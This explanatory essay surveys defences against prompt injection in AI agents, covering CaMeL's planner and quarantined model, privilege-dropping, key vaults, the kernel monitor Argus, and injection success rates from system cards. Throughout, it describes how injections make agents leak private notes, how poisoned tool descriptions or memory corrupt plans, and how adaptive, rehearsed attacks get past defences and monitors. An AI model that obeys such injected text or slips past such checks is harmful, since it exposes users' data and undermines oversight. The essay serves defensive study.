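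Information can also leak in less obvious ways. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a formal model of an assistant that answers messages and has access to private notes. With two models but no labels, an injection can make the quarantined model copy the notes into its answer, which the program then sends. With labels, the message never goes out, whatever the quarantined model does. Two weaknesses remain:

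- If the attacker can see the contents of refused requests, for example in an error log, the refusals themselves reveal the notes. Showing only which tool was refused is harmless.
- If the program chooses between two actions based on private information, the choice can reveal it. For example, the program might send one of two fixed replies depending on whether the notes mention a debt. Both replies are harmless text, so labels that follow only data and not the program's choices would miss the leak.

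Some useful requests don't fit the design. For example, a user may want the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests about the meeting room. *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* points out that the planning model can't write a program for this because the steps are in an email it isn't allowed to read. Letting it read the email would bring back the original vulnerability.

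Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits that he has trouble with such rules. Strict policies also produce many confirmation requests, which users may stop reading. CaMeL's developers acknowledge both problems and state that prompt injection is not fully solved.

CaMeL also relies on the planning model's input being safe. If the planner reads tool descriptions, a hostile tool server could use them to influence the plan. *SPA* (2026) describes a related design, ACE, that prevents this. ACE first writes a plan from the user's request alone, using imaginary tools such as "something that sends a message", and only later matches them to the tools the user has installed. A poisoned memory that the planner loads could also corrupt the plan. So could a router that alters the program on its way back from the planning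 model, unless the provider signs it.

Adopting CaMeL means rebuilding the part of an application that calls tools, which Kashyap and colleagues consider its main practical drawback. CaMeL can also improve privacy. Reading an email is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer, and the planning model's provider then never receives the user's mail.

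### Limits outside the model

David C recommends a simpler rule that requires no new programming language. The idea, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A stranger can't delete the user's files, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. The email assistant would lose its tools for sending and deleting whenever it opens outside mail. It could still write a summary, but the user would have to send any replies.

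Developers can also keep secrets where the model can't read them. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a vault that holds an agent's login keys. The agent names the service it wants to use, and trusted software adds the key only to requests addressed to that service. In 16 checks, the key never appeared anywhere the agent could read it. The researchers work for the company that makes the vault and describe their study as small. They conclude that the vault reduces the danger of indirect injection but doesn't resolve it, because an agent that can't read a key can still use it to do harm.

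Argus, a system by Kashyap and colleagues, enforces limits in the kernel, the core of the operating system. An agent's programs must go through the kernel to open files, start other programs or connect to the network. Argus records what the user asked for and checks these operations against it. If an agent that is supposed to fix a bug tries to send a login key to an unknown server, Argus stops only the program making the attempt, before the operation completes. It then reports what it blocked so that the agent can continue the task another way. After a limited number of such interventions, Argus ends the session.

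An administrator can attach Argus to an existing agent without changing the agent's code, which avoids CaMeL's main practical drawback. In a test published in November 2026 with nine kinds of attack and 126 attack runs, Argus stopped an average of 74.1% of attacks across four models, and the agents kept 96.8 to 98.4% of their usefulness. The share of attacks stopped ranged from 61.1 to 100%, which is surprisingly wide for a defence meant to be independent of the model.

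On average, about a quarter of the attacks got through. Argus has to judge whether an operation fits the user's request, which is vaguer than checking whether an address has a trusted label. It would probably also help less with an email assistant whose tools run on someone else's servers, since sending a message to the accountant and sending one to an attacker may look much the same from the user's computer. A false due date involves no suspicious operation for Argus to detect.

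### Recent results from the model developers

Model developers now report the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's safety. System cards are the best public source on current products, but each developer designs its own tests.

OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection. Its failure rate was therefore 287 times as high for indirect injection (2.87%) as for direct injection (0.01%). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern for an earlier model, with low failure rates for direct attacks and higher ones for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content.

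Anthropic's figures vary considerably with the setting. VentureBeat reports those for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Digital Applied (2026) reports the coding figures from the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which was published in June.

| Model | Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
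| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with added safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |

The same model resisted every attack in one environment, but most attacks succeeded against it in another. A company that reads only the coding result could therefore badly misjudge how well an agent that operates a browser resists attacks.

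Assessments of the June card also differ. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan and was otherwise broadly comparable to earlier models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that this finding gets little prominence in the card, under a reassuring headline. The two may be describing different tests, since the 319-page card contains many. Later in June, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was more robust to injection than Claude Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark.

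Both companies have since published newer cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's new card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* on 11 November. The figures above therefore show the range and recent direction of results, but today's best models may do better.

### Why a low rate may not be enough

An attacker who fails once can usually send another email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

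P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an assistant resists each attack with 99% probability (p = 1%) and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts (k = 100) succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the success rate for a single attempt would have to be about 0.01%.

The same calculation applies to the recent results. At a failure rate of 2.87%, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 independent attempts. Anthropic's coding tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If the 0.41% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the share of individual attempts that worked, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time, compared with 99% for Opus 4.8. If it is the share of whole series of attempts that succeeded, the risk is much lower. It is hard to interpret a published rate without knowing which of the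 two it measures.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate the risk. At 17.8% per attempt, it predicts a 79% chance of success after eight attempts on Opus 4.6's graphical interface and almost certain success long before 200, but the measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Some scenarios were probably much harder than others, so repeated failures on one of them made further failure likely.

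It can also understate the risk, because attackers learn from their failures. The adapted attacks by Nasr and colleagues worked so well because each round built on the results of earlier ones. An attacker might also practise on their own copy of the product and send the victim only a payload that already works.

Failed attempts give the defender a chance to notice an attack. David C advises companies to log what the model reads and writes and to watch for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. Such monitoring works better against someone who keeps attacking one company than against someone who sends a single email to each of a thousand companies.

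### Can models become robust enough?

Training has made models more resistant to prompt injection, and the best evidence for relying on it is the trend in the system cards. In coding tests, adaptive attacks succeeded about a fifth as often against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as against its Opus 4.8. The two commercial models tested on instructions found on the web almost never followed them.

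Perfection may also be the wrong standard. People fall for fraudulent emails too, and Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, did so while jet-lagged. Companies still let employees read email and make payments, so it might seem strange to refuse the same access to a model that fell for tricks less often than a careful employee.

The comparison with employees is weaker than it looks, because an attacker can rehearse thousands of times on an exact copy of a model but not of a person. Many companies also use the same model, so a payload that works on one installation has a good chance of working on others, while a trick that fools one employee may not fool the next.

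In guidance for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises companies to treat prompt injection as a risk that will remain, and to reduce its likelihood and limit its consequences with safeguards that don't depend on a language model. He tells buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison writes that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security, and endorses the principle that untrusted input should never be able to trigger consequential actions.

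The strongest support for this position is that Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 defences, most of which had looked nearly perfect in their developers' tests. The proof that models that mix instructions and data can't prevent every injection adds some support.

The evidence favours containment wherever a single failure would be serious, as with payments, private files or commands on a company's computers. The trend in the system cards is encouraging, but it comes mostly from the developers' own tests, and Opus 4.6's good result in one setting did not carry over to another. A well-trained model may already be good enough for an assistant that only sorts newsletters.

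Containment alone can keep a stranger's email from triggering a payment, but not from putting a false date in a summary, so the model's judgement still matters there. It is also hard for individuals to apply. Willison notes that designs like CaMeL don't help people who connect tools from different developers themselves, and that their only safe option is to avoid combining private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. David C advises companies that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.
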